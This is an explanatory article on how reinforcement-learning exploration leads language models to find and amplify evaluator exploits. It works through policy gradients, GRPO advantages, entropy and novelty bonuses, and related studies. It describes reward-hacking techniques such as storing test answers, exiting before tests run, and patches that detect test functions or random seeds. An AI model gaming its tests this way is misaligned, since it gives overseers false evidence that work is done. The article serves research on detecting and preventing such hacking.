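# How exploration and self-chosen inputs in reinforcement learning lead to evaluator exploits

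## What changes when a model's own outputs decide what gets scored?

Reinforcement learning methods train a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, an evaluator scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Companies that build large language models use reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text. The evaluator may be a human rater, a second model that predicts human ratings (a reward model), or a program such as a test suite.

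Evaluators give high scores to some outputs that fail at what the evaluator is meant to measure. If the model produces such an output during training, the algorithm reinforces it along with the good ones. Researchers call the result reward hacking. Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable to it because the model being trained produces the outputs that the evaluator scores.

### Two objectives

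In supervised learning, someone collects the examples first. Each example pairs an input xᵢ with a target answer yᵢ, and training looks for parameters θ (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that make the average error over all N examples as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and the loss ℓ measures how far that answer is from the target. For a language model that learns from written demonstrations, the loss is small when the model gives the demonstrated text a high probability. The parameters appear only inside the loss, so changing them doesn't change which N examples are in the sum or how much weight each one has. Some targets may be wrong, but a developer can look for them before training starts, because training adds no new examples.

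Reinforcement learning replaces the target answers with a score. *ARCA* (2026) writes the objective for language models in its usual form:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π_θ(· | x)

D is a collection of prompts. The policy π_θ is the model, treated as a probability distribution over outputs y given a prompt x. R(x, y) is the reward, for example the share of unit tests that a program passes, and E is the average over randomly drawn prompts and outputs. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make this average large. This time θ appears in the distribution that supplies the outputs, not in the scoring function, so changing the parameters changes which outputs go into the average.

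*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) treats reinforcement learning as one case of the general problem of improving an average by changing the distribution it is taken over, which also arises in queueing theory and in pricing financial options. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that fine-tuning on demonstrations moves a language model towards given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while reinforcement learning rates whole responses that the model has generated. Lambert also calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

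The prompts in D are still fixed in advance. When the task is to give one answer to one question, the model controls only what reaches the evaluator. In longer tasks, the model's later inputs also depend on its earlier outputs. For example, a coding agent that edits a file and then runs the program will next read an error message that its edit caused.

### Mistakes that compound

Early work on this dependence studied compounding mistakes and did not involve a flawed evaluator. In imitation learning, a model learns to act by copying an expert, such as a person steering a car in a racing game. The traditional method is supervised learning, which trains the model to predict the expert's action in each situation (state) the expert met. Once the model drives, however, its own steering determines which view of the road comes next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to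 No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a small error can take the car to a place where the expert never drove. The model has no examples from there, so it is likely to err again and end up further away.

Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on how much worse than an expert a model can do when it imitates that expert imperfectly. Suppose the model departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and a run lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The model's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, errors that never led to further errors would add about 0.1 to the cost of a run, but under the bound, errors can add up to 10. The bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the cost does grow with the square of the run's length.

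Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects expert labels for the states that the model reaches. The first round trains a model on the expert's own runs. In each later round, the model acts, the expert marks the right action for every state it reached, and the model is retrained on all the data collected so far. The extra cost now grows as uTε, where ε is the error rate on the states the model visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of finishing the run under the expert's control. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to T.

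So self-chosen states are the solution in DAgger, because the model needs to train on the states its own mistakes lead to. Reinforcement learning does this by default. But DAgger also needs an expert who gives the right answer in every state the model reaches, however odd. Ross and colleagues can assume this because their goal is to match the expert. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator replaces the expert, and nobody can assume that it works on outputs its builders never thought of.

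### A coding task and three kinds of output

For example, a prompt might ask for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The evaluator runs three tests. The list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, the list 5 should give 5, and the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 should give 3. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all three and 0 otherwise.

A correct solution sorts the list and finds the middle. A failed attempt, such as a function that returns the first element, gets at least one test wrong. An exploit passes all three tests without computing medians. One exploit compares its input with the three lists in the tests and returns a stored answer. Another returns the mean, which happens to equal the median on all three lists.

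The proxy reward is the score that the test suite gives. The true reward is the score that a flawless evaluator would give, which here is 1 for a program that finds the median of any list and 0 for everything else. An evaluator exploit is an output that scores highly because of a flaw in the evaluator but fails at what the evaluator should measure. This definition doesn't depend on intent. The program that returns the mean and the one with stored answers are both exploits and get the same reward, although only the first could plausibly be a sincere mistake.

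Evaluators also reject some correct work. In controlled experiments on arithmetic problems, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*) found that wrongful acceptances did more lasting harm than wrongful rejections. The rejections mostly slowed training, since the model could learn to avoid whatever triggered them.

Real test suites have gaps like the ones in the median task. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many automatically generated tests to *HumanEval*, a widely used set of programming problems, and exposed a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had let through. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write patches for real software issues that would pass the tests without solving the issue. One patch set encryption options only for the literal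 file names used in the test. Another checked which functions were currently running and skipped the fix if they included either of two test functions. Rajan also checked agent transcripts that developers had already used as training data, and found a patch that recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table.

Definitions of reward hacking differ on how bad the outcome has to be. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over all policies, including those that choose actions at random, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says hacking occurs when the optimized policy earns less true reward than a base policy. For a language model, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement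 learning. By this definition, a model could produce many exploits without hacking if it still solved as many tasks as before.

### The policy gradient

To raise the average score, the training algorithm has to know how J changes with θ. For one prompt, J is a sum over every possible output, Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(x, y), and there are far too many outputs to list. A piece of calculus gets around this. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π_θ equals π_θ ∇ log π_θ. Substituting that into the sum turns its gradient back into an average over the policy's own outputs. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the result, the policy gradient, in the notation of language models:

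∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π_θ(· | x)

The term ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that most increases the log-probability of producing y. R(x, y) is a single number that sets how far to move in that direction. The average is over outputs from the current policy. To estimate it, the algorithm samples some outputs, has the evaluator score them, multiplies each output's direction by its score and averages the results.

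A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a whole program is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The program's single score multiplies every term in that sum, so if a program with stored answers passes, the lines that hold those answers get the same weight as the rest.

Most algorithms first subtract a baseline from the score to make the estimate less noisy. GRPO, a common choice for language models, uses the average score of a group of outputs for the same prompt. If a group of eight programs for the median task contains one honest solution, one exploit and six failures, the average is 0.25. The honest solution and the exploit each count for +0.75, and each failure counts for −0.25. GRPO then divides all eight values by the spread of the scores, so the honest solution and the exploit still count equally.

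Only sampled outputs contribute to the update. If the group of eight had contained no exploit, the gap in the tests would not have affected that step. The update would have included no reward for the exploit, though the exploit's probability might still have changed, because all outputs share the same parameters and their probabilities must sum to one.

The formula also contains no gradient of R. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that this kind of estimator works with a black-box scoring function because it never needs that function's gradient. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the pathwise estimator, which differentiates through the scoring function and follows its slope towards higher scores. The pathwise estimator needs a smooth scoring function, and a suite of pass-or-fail tests is not smooth.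 The policy-gradient estimator needs only the score, but its estimates are noisier.

A single program's score does not show where the tests have gaps. Like a good solution, an exploit enters training when the policy happens to produce it.

### One error in 10,000

An evaluator's error rate is an average over a particular set of outputs. Suppose the test suite for the median task misjudges one in 10,000 outputs from the base policy. A developer who checked 1,000 of those outputs by hand would have about a 90% chance of finding no errors. The shares below are invented, but they show how the error rate changes when the policy changes.

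| Output | Proxy reward | True reward | Share under the base policy | Share after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | 79.99% | 30% |
| Exploit | 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 60% |

The average proxy reward rises from about 0.20 to 0.70 while the average true reward falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The test suite's error rate rises from one in 10,000 to six in ten, even though the tests haven't changed. Whether training changes a policy this much depends on how often the policy samples the exploit and on what else earns reward. With a fixed dataset, the error rate that a developer measures beforehand applies throughout training.

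Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, observed something similar in mathematics. They fine-tuned a small language model to judge whether an answer matched the reference, and used it to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. On a fixed labelled set, fine-tuning raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used it as the evaluator in reinforcement learning. After about 450 iterations the training reward jumped, but the same policy's scores from a stronger grading model showed no such improvement and later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The labelled set came from models attempting the problems, so it presumably held few such answers.

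The same judge without fine-tuning had scored worse on the fixed set, but it was not visibly exploited during the same training. It still accepted empty symbols about 24% of the time when Huang and colleagues fed them to it directly, and they suspect that their policy was too weak to find this weakness. A different judge, which gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of the stronger model's grades throughout training.

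A policy can shift towards an evaluator's errors only if they depend on its output. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it follows from some other property of the question or answer. No policy can raise its share of random errors. The initial rate of systematic errors was a poor predictor of how much they harmed the final results. In one experiment, the evaluator accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. When the researchers restricted this to one side, the initial error rate fell but the final results got worse, apparently because the one-sided reward pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates. In another experiment, the evaluator accepted any output that contained the word "python". The model began writing Python-like code followed by a made-up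 result, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. However, triggers that were rare at the start and went with wrong answers tended to disappear during training.

Rajan's audit shows the same dependence without any training. It covered the tests for 49 tasks from *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark of real software issues, and counted a task as hackable if its tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. With one model as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With a stronger model and the same instructions, 57.8% were, averaged over three runs. These attackers were trying to cheat and had seen part of the correct fix, so neither rate predicts how often an ordinary training run would hit a gap in the tests. But the tests were identical both times, and Rajan concludes that such a rate depends on both the tests and the attacker.

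Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic evaluators and came to a similar view, that the harm from an error depended less on its frequency than on whether the policy could find and reproduce it. Almost all the published error rates they collected came from fixed sets of outputs. They think these rates may understate how often a policy can produce exploitable errors, but note that nobody has yet measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

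A leaky evaluator, one that accepts some wrong answers, does not always make the trained model noticeably worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 basic Python tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with a much larger set (about 105 per task). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and close to half of the wrongly accepted programs that Zhang audited contained real bugs. On held-out tasks, however, the two versions of the main model ended only 0.20 points apart. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 training steps, or over 800 when Zhang extended the run. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer runs. The models had already produced the same wrong programs before training, which suggests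 that training rewarded their existing mistakes rather than leading them to new ones.

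## How does policy-gradient training find a rare exploit and make it common?

Some exploits, unlike the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment, are so rare in the base policy that a developer may never have seen one. For training to make such an exploit common, the policy must first sample it at least once (discovery), and the updates must then raise its probability (amplification).

### Discovery

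Suppose a training run draws 64,000 rollouts per step, and each rollout has probability p of using a certain exploit. The expected number of exploits per step is 64,000 × p. If p is 1 in 10,000, that comes to 6.4, and the exploit will almost certainly turn up in the first step. If p is 1 in 100 million, it comes to 0.00064, and the first exploit takes about 1,560 steps on average. A run that stops after 200 steps has about a 12% chance of sampling it.

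Some real runs are this large. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model on 512 answers to each of 128 prompts, or 65,536 rollouts per step. Their longest run at this setting drew about 20 million samples in 191 steps, including some that the algorithm discarded because the answers to a prompt had all passed or all failed. In 20 million samples, the 1-in-10,000 exploit would appear about 2,000 times, and the 1-in-100-million exploit would have about an 18% chance of appearing at least once.

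Here p is an average over all the prompts in a step, which favours exploits that work on any prompt. In the coding environments of *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, for example, a program could pass by exiting with a success code before the tests ran, or by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The policy can find tricks like these on any prompt, so they get far more chances to turn up than the correct solution to a single problem, which can appear only when the policy attempts that problem.

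Sampling the base policy before training gives only weak reassurance. If a developer checks 10,000 outputs and finds no exploit, its probability could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a training step with 64,000 rollouts would produce about 19 exploits, even in the first step. In *reward hacking indicators*, the research group EleutherAI tried to estimate such small probabilities by importance sampling, which makes the exploit more likely and then corrects the estimate for that change. The estimates were poor early in a run, but they could be used to predict when a model was on track to learn an exploit.

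### Amplification

The simplest case is a policy with two possible outputs, an exploit and an ordinary failure. The exploit has probability p and earns D more reward than the failure. A single parameter z (a logit) sets the probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so z is 0 when the two outputs are equally likely and about −9.2 when p is 1 in 10,000.

The average reward is the failure's reward plus pD. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the gradient of the average reward is Dp(1 − p). Plain gradient ascent moves z at that speed:

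dz/dt = Dp(1 − p)

Time t is the number of small updates multiplied by the learning rate. Converting from z back to p brings in the factor p(1 − p) a second time:

dp/dt = Dp²(1 − p)²

While p is small, this is close to Dp², so 1/p falls at the constant rate D. For an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 to make up half of all outputs, 1/p has to fall from 10,000 to 2, which takes about 10,000/D. In general, reaching half takes about 1/(p₀D), where p₀ is the starting probability.

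The square appears because rarity slows the increase in two ways. The policy seldom samples a rare output, so that output contributes little to the average gradient. And when a probability is close to zero, changing its logit barely changes it. Most of the time therefore passes while the exploit is still too rare to notice, and on a chart of training it would seem to appear suddenly. Getting from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 takes half the total time, while getting from 1% to 50% takes about a hundredth of it.

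Natural gradient ascent avoids most of this delay. It measures step size by how much the policy's output distribution changes rather than by how far the parameters move. To do this, it divides the gradient by the Fisher information, which for a single logit is also p(1 − p). The two factors cancel and leave dz/dt = D, so the logit climbs at a constant speed. An exploit that starts at probability p therefore becomes common after a time of about ln(1/p)/D. For a 1-in-10,000 exploit with D = 1, this is about 9 units of time, compared with 10,000 for the plain gradient.

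*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the same update for any number of actions. An action's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(ηA), where η is the step size and A, the advantage, is how far the action's expected reward exceeds the policy's average. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies this as the multiplicative weights rule, an older method from online learning. If an exploit's advantage stays steady, its probability grows by a constant factor per step. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), progress with the plain gradient and softmax probabilities (the many-action version of the formula for p above) can take exponentially long in the worst case, when the best action's probability gets too close to zero.

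All of these rates describe average updates. In practice, even the natural gradient does nothing for an exploit before the policy first samples it.

### Rare successes in GRPO

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, falls between the plain and natural gradients, because the spread it divides by (the group's standard deviation) is small when successes are rare. Suppose one of G rollouts earns 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so the lone success gets an advantage of

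(1 − 1/G) ÷ (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

With G = 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, a lone success gets an advantage of about 7.9, and each of the 63 failures gets about −0.13. If half the group had succeeded, each success would have got 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general formula for a success's advantage as √((1 − p)/p), where p is now the share of rollouts that succeed. GRPO therefore gives the greatest weight to successes on prompts where the policy almost always fails. This helps a model learn from a lucky solution to a hard problem, but a lone exploit that the evaluator scores as a success gets the same advantage.

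Some group methods give rare successes less extra weight than GRPO does. Liu and colleagues subtract the group's average reward but divide by the spread of rewards across the whole batch. A lone success then counts about twice as much as a success in a group where half the attempts succeed, compared with about eight times as much in GRPO.

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that such choices change the objective. With pass-or-fail rewards, several popular algorithms maximize different functions of the probability that the evaluator accepts an answer. The basic policy gradient maximizes the probability itself. GRPO with large groups maximizes the arcsine of its square root, which is steeper near zero. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model only on accepted answers, maximizes something close to the logarithm, which is steeper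 still. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions, since all of them are highest when every answer passes. But the steepness near zero affects how quickly a rare exploit becomes common.

Putting these functions into the two-output case, with D = 1, gives the time an exploit needs to reach half of all outputs:

| Method | Starting at 1 in 10,000 | Starting at 1 in 100 million |
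|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 10,000 | 100 million |
| GRPO, groups of 64 | 1,300 | 13 million |
| GRPO, very large groups | 200 | 20,000 |
| Natural gradient | 9 | 18 |

With groups of 64, an exploit this rare almost never appears twice in a group. The average GRPO update is then √63 times the plain one, and the time still grows in proportion to 1/p until the exploit is common enough to appear in most groups. The useful comparison is along each row, which shows how much longer the exploit takes to become common when it starts out 10,000 times rarer. The figures don't predict the number of training steps, because each method would have its own learning rate and a language model has billions of parameters, so one update changes many related outputs together.

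### Competition with honest solutions

The two-output case leaves out honest solutions, which also earn reward. GRPO reinforces an exploit most on tasks where honest attempts fail. An exploit that is the only success in a group of 64 gets an advantage of 7.9, compared with about 0.33 if about 90% of the group passes. If every rollout passes, all the advantages are zero and the exploit isn't reinforced.

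On tasks where honest solutions sometimes succeed, they get the same advantage as the exploit and usually start out more common. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the gradient for an action's logit as the action's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. In the median task from the previous section, the honest solution began at 20% and the exploit at 0.01%, so the honest solution's logit would rise 2,000 times as fast. The natural gradient would raise both logits equally and leave the ratio of the two probabilities unchanged. Training on that task alone is therefore unlikely to produce the exploit's rise to 60% shown in the earlier table. To reach that level, the exploit would need a higher reward than the honest solution, or reinforcement from other tasks where honest attempts fail.

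Policy-gradient training can take a long time to favour the highest-reward action if a slightly worse one starts out more common. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When they swapped those two starting probabilities, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to leave it. If the highest-reward action were an exploit, a more common honest answer with nearly the same reward could keep it rare for most of a run.

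Some evidence from language models fits this picture. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed that tracks true reward alongside the proxy, two models began to cheat when their true reward levelled off, after honest attempts had stopped improving. Two other models began to cheat as their true reward dropped, but this is weaker evidence about the cause, since cheating would itself lower the true reward.

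Developers' choice of tasks often favors exploits over legitimate solutions. To make training more efficient, the replication with the exit-code exploit filtered out problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try and problems whose tests took too long. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass, but removing easy problems also removes the tasks on which an exploit offers the least advantage.

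Failure may also make the policy more likely to sample an exploit. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories without any hacking to find a direction in three models' activations that tracks how badly a task is going. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, activation along this direction rose over the turns before a hack. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction from one model, Qwen3.6-27B, reduced cheating, but subtracting more led the model to read failing tests as passing. The link was weaker in GPT-OSS-20B, where the signal separated hacks from honest solutions but not from honest failures. If the pattern holds more widely, p, the chance of sampling an exploit, is higher on the tasks where a success also earns the largest advantage.

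### Stepping stones

A model shares parameters across its outputs, so the parameters that make it store a test's answers in one program also affect the programs it writes for other tasks. If the exploit earns a large advantage on a few tasks where honest attempts fail, training can raise its probability on tasks where the policy has never sampled it. The policy then samples it there too, and those samples also earn reward.

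How readily reinforcement learning makes an exploit common seems to depend on the model. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to produce hacking through reinforcement learning. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily in supervised fine-tuning tests.

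An output closely related to a working exploit may also earn no reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examined 14 families of exploits, such as gibberish or an opening phrase like "Thought process:", against language models acting as judges. The share of problems on which a judge accepted a given string could differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points. GRPO reinforces the specific strings that the policy samples, so the experiment measured acceptance separately for each string.

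Partial credit provides another route to a rare exploit. Suppose a program for the median task earns reward only if it passes all three tests, and the policy writes in a stored answer for each test with probability 1 in 500, independently of the others. All three stored answers then appear together in 1 program in 125 million. Even if all 64,000 rollouts in each step went to this task, the full exploit would take nearly 2,000 steps to appear, on average.

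Now suppose each passed test earns a third of the reward. A program that would otherwise fail every test earns 1/3 by storing one answer, and programs with any given stored answer appear about 128 times a step. Once storing one answer is common, storing a second earns another third, and storing a third completes the exploit. Under the plain gradient, each of these stages takes about 1,500 units of time, or 4,500 in all. Learning the full exploit in a single stage would take about 125 million. The choices in a real program aren't independent, and a model that has stored one answer is probably more likely to store another, which would make the full exploit less rare than this calculation assumes. Developers use partial credit because it helps the model learn honest solutions in the same way.

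A few examples can help bring a rare output within reach of policy-gradient training, as experiments with honest solutions show. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for mathematics problems that a model hardly ever solved, or failed to solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 such problems, then applied ordinary GRPO to problems in a selected range of difficulty. Across five models, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. GRPO without the guidance or the selection lowered it by 0.5 points. The algorithm doesn't require the solutions to be honest, so a few examples of an exploit in the fine-tuning data could plausibly bring that exploit within reach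 too.

An exploit's starting frequency doesn't reliably predict when it will become common. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack, and finds that policies that hack more at the start don't always reach that point sooner. Even with the same initial policy, changing the order of the tasks, the number of rollouts or the learning rate could markedly change the results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) compared checkpoints (saved copies of a model from during training) using a probe for a learned precursor to hacking. Twenty steps later, checkpoints that had hacked less than 5% of the time but scored high on the probe were hacking 37% of the time, while those that had hacked 15–30% of the time but scored low were hacking 25% of the time.

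### Exploits the policy never samples

Policy-gradient training doesn't reinforce an exploit that the policy never samples. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, built a wider argument on this point in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argued that a policy gradient strengthens whatever computations led to the rewards the model actually received. The essay was responding to a common expectation that reinforcement learning would produce systems that seek reward for its own sake, for instance by seizing the button that delivers it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin gets better at putting rubbish in bins, but if it never presses the button, no update favours pressing it. Turner also argued that the conditions of some theorems guaranteeing that a learner ends up with the highest-reward policy fail in practice, because no real system tries every action.

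The mathematics of GRPO supports this for any single prompt. Cai and colleagues point out that when every rollout in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. Mroueh proves that GRPO, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, raises the probability of success above its starting value, but the proof assumes that this value is above zero. Davis and Recht write that "no sophisticated implementation of policy gradient can circumvent this constraint". They are discussing correct answers, but their analysis counts any answer the evaluator accepts as correct, so the constraint also applies to exploits.

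An exploit's probability can change even when the policy hasn't sampled it. Liu and colleagues worked out the direction of this change for a single update, in a simplified model that treats each token as a separate choice. When wrong tokens hold most of the sampled probability, the update makes them less likely and unsampled tokens more likely. Unsampled tokens become less likely when correct tokens dominate the batch. The change doesn't depend on how the evaluator would have scored the unsampled tokens, so it can't specifically favor an exploit. But it could make one likely enough for the policy to sample, especially on tasks where nearly every attempt fails.

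If a language model never produces a particular text during a training run, that text is usually improbable rather than impossible. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that softmax gives every permitted text some probability, though many texts are too unlikely to appear in any practical number of samples. They compared six reinforcement-trained models with their base models, using between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. Questions that only the trained model solved made up at most 2% of its successes. Most of the improvement came from making existing solutions more reliable. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, for example, one trained model succeeded 96% of the time in a single attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts.

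Researchers disagree about how general this is. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the base model already contained all the trained models' reasoning paths. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the apparent limit to sampling too few rollouts. The evidence leaves room for training to discover exploits that repeated sampling on one question would probably miss. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in 8,192 attempts at one question, but if it worked on every prompt, a run with 64,000 rollouts per step would sample it about once every 16 steps.

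The main reply to Turner's argument is that language models don't begin reinforcement learning from scratch. Their training text includes discussions of test suites, loopholes and cheating, so they may produce an exploit far more often than blind trial and error would. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner acknowledges that the original essay overlooked that such models already know what reward is. Turner has also come to see reward-seeking as more likely than in the 2022 essay, but distinguishes it from what Turner calls specification gaming, such as storing the answers to unit tests. Turner considers nearly all the hacking observed so far to be specification gaming, which the 2022 argument never ruled out.

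Fine-tuning on text about reward hacking can change how often a model hacks, even without any reward. Researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned pretrained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking, with one set written to encourage it and another to discourage it. Most of the change in the models' hacking rates came within the first 64 steps. If such text raised an exploit's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, the first step of reinforcement learning would have about six exploits to reinforce, whereas before it would have taken an average of 1,560 steps for one to appear.

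## Do entropy bonuses and other exploration methods make exploits easier to reach?

Exploration methods make a policy try more kinds of output. Developers use them to find rare honest solutions, but the added variety also makes rare exploits easier to find. These methods can also keep the policy producing some honest solutions after it has found an exploit, which makes their overall effect harder to predict. Methods that reward the policy for trying something new have a further problem, because the policy can also exploit the evaluator that assigns this reward.

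### Temperature and entropy

The simplest exploration method is to raise the sampling temperature. The sampler divides the next-token logits by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. If a single two-way choice separates an exploit from an ordinary failure, dividing by T raises the odds of the exploit to the power 1/T. At T = 1.2, a 1-in-10,000 exploit becomes about 4.6 times as likely, and a 1-in-100-million exploit about 22 times as likely. With 64,000 rollouts per step, the rarer exploit would first appear after about 73 steps on average, compared with 1,560 at T = 1.

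A higher temperature also makes every other unlikely token more probable. *Let it Calm* (2025) notes that a high temperature gives more variety but also more nonsense, while a low one gives repetitive answers. It proposes starting each response at a high temperature and then lowering it, because variety helps most near the beginning. This might help a model find exploits as well as honest solutions, since a coding agent's decision to edit the tests instead of the program, for example, could come early in its response.

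Temperature changes how the policy samples, while an entropy bonus changes what training aims for. The entropy of a policy is H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) log π(y). It is zero if the policy always gives the same output, and it is highest when all outputs are equally likely. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds it to the objective:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)] + α E[H(π_θ(· | x))]

The coefficient α sets how much weight the spread gets relative to the reward. For a single prompt, the best policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to exp(R/α), so two outputs with the same reward end up equally likely, even if one was rare at the start. Without the bonus, any split of probability between the two is equally good.

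In theory, entropy protects against flawed rewards. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that maximizing reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case reward over a set of reward functions. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) concludes that a policy trained this way on one reward function is sure to do well on all similar ones. However, a function doesn't count as similar if it lowers the reward of any state or action too much. The guarantee is therefore more useful against small errors than against an exploit that scores 1 and deserves 0, which is a large error on one output.

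### A worked case

In the median task, the honest solution started at 20% and the exploit at 0.01%, a ratio of 2,000 to 1. Let u be the logarithm of the exploit's probability divided by the honest solution's, so u starts at about −7.6 and equals 0 when the two are equally common. Under natural gradient ascent with an entropy bonus,

du/dt = ΔR − αu

where ΔR is how much more reward the exploit earns than the honest solution. The first term moves u at a constant speed, and the second pulls it towards zero. The table compares an exploit that earns the same reward as the honest solution with one that earns 0.2 more, perhaps because the evaluator also rewards short programs.

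| Exploit's extra reward | α | Time until the exploit is a third of accepted programs | Honest share of accepted programs at time 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never | 99.95% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 24 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35 | 0.0004% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 13 | 12% |

When the rewards are equal, the bonus does harm by spreading an exploit that would otherwise have stayed at 1 in 2,000. When the exploit earns more, the bonus makes it spread almost three times as fast but stops it from taking over completely. If the developer notices at time 100 and fixes the tests, a step of 64,000 rollouts on this task would contain more than 7,000 honest solutions to reinforce with the bonus in place. Without the bonus, only about 1 in 240,000 programs would be honest solutions, and most steps would contain none.

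A real policy chooses among very many programs, so the bonus would favour whichever kind has more variants. Language-model training usually measures entropy one token at a time, so a new variable name can count as much as a new approach. Wu and colleagues found that some reinforcement-trained models became less certain about their next token on average while their final answers became less varied. A policy could therefore have high token entropy and still use the same exploit every time.

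### Bonuses for novelty and curiosity

A count-based bonus rewards the policy for reaching states it has seldom visited. A common form adds β/√N(s) to the reward, where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. The bonus is β on the first visit and β/10 on the hundredth. A new state gets the same bonus whether it leads to an honest solution or an exploit, and the bonus shrinks with repeated visits.

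Counting visits to states works only if states recur. For cases with too many states to count, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes "pseudo-counts", which use a model of how common each kind of state is. Long texts rarely repeat exactly, so almost every output would be new under plain counts. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead derives its bonus from the language model's hidden states (its internal activations).

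Curiosity bonuses pay for surprise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained a second network to predict what the agent would observe after each action, and rewarded the agent by

r_t = −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t)

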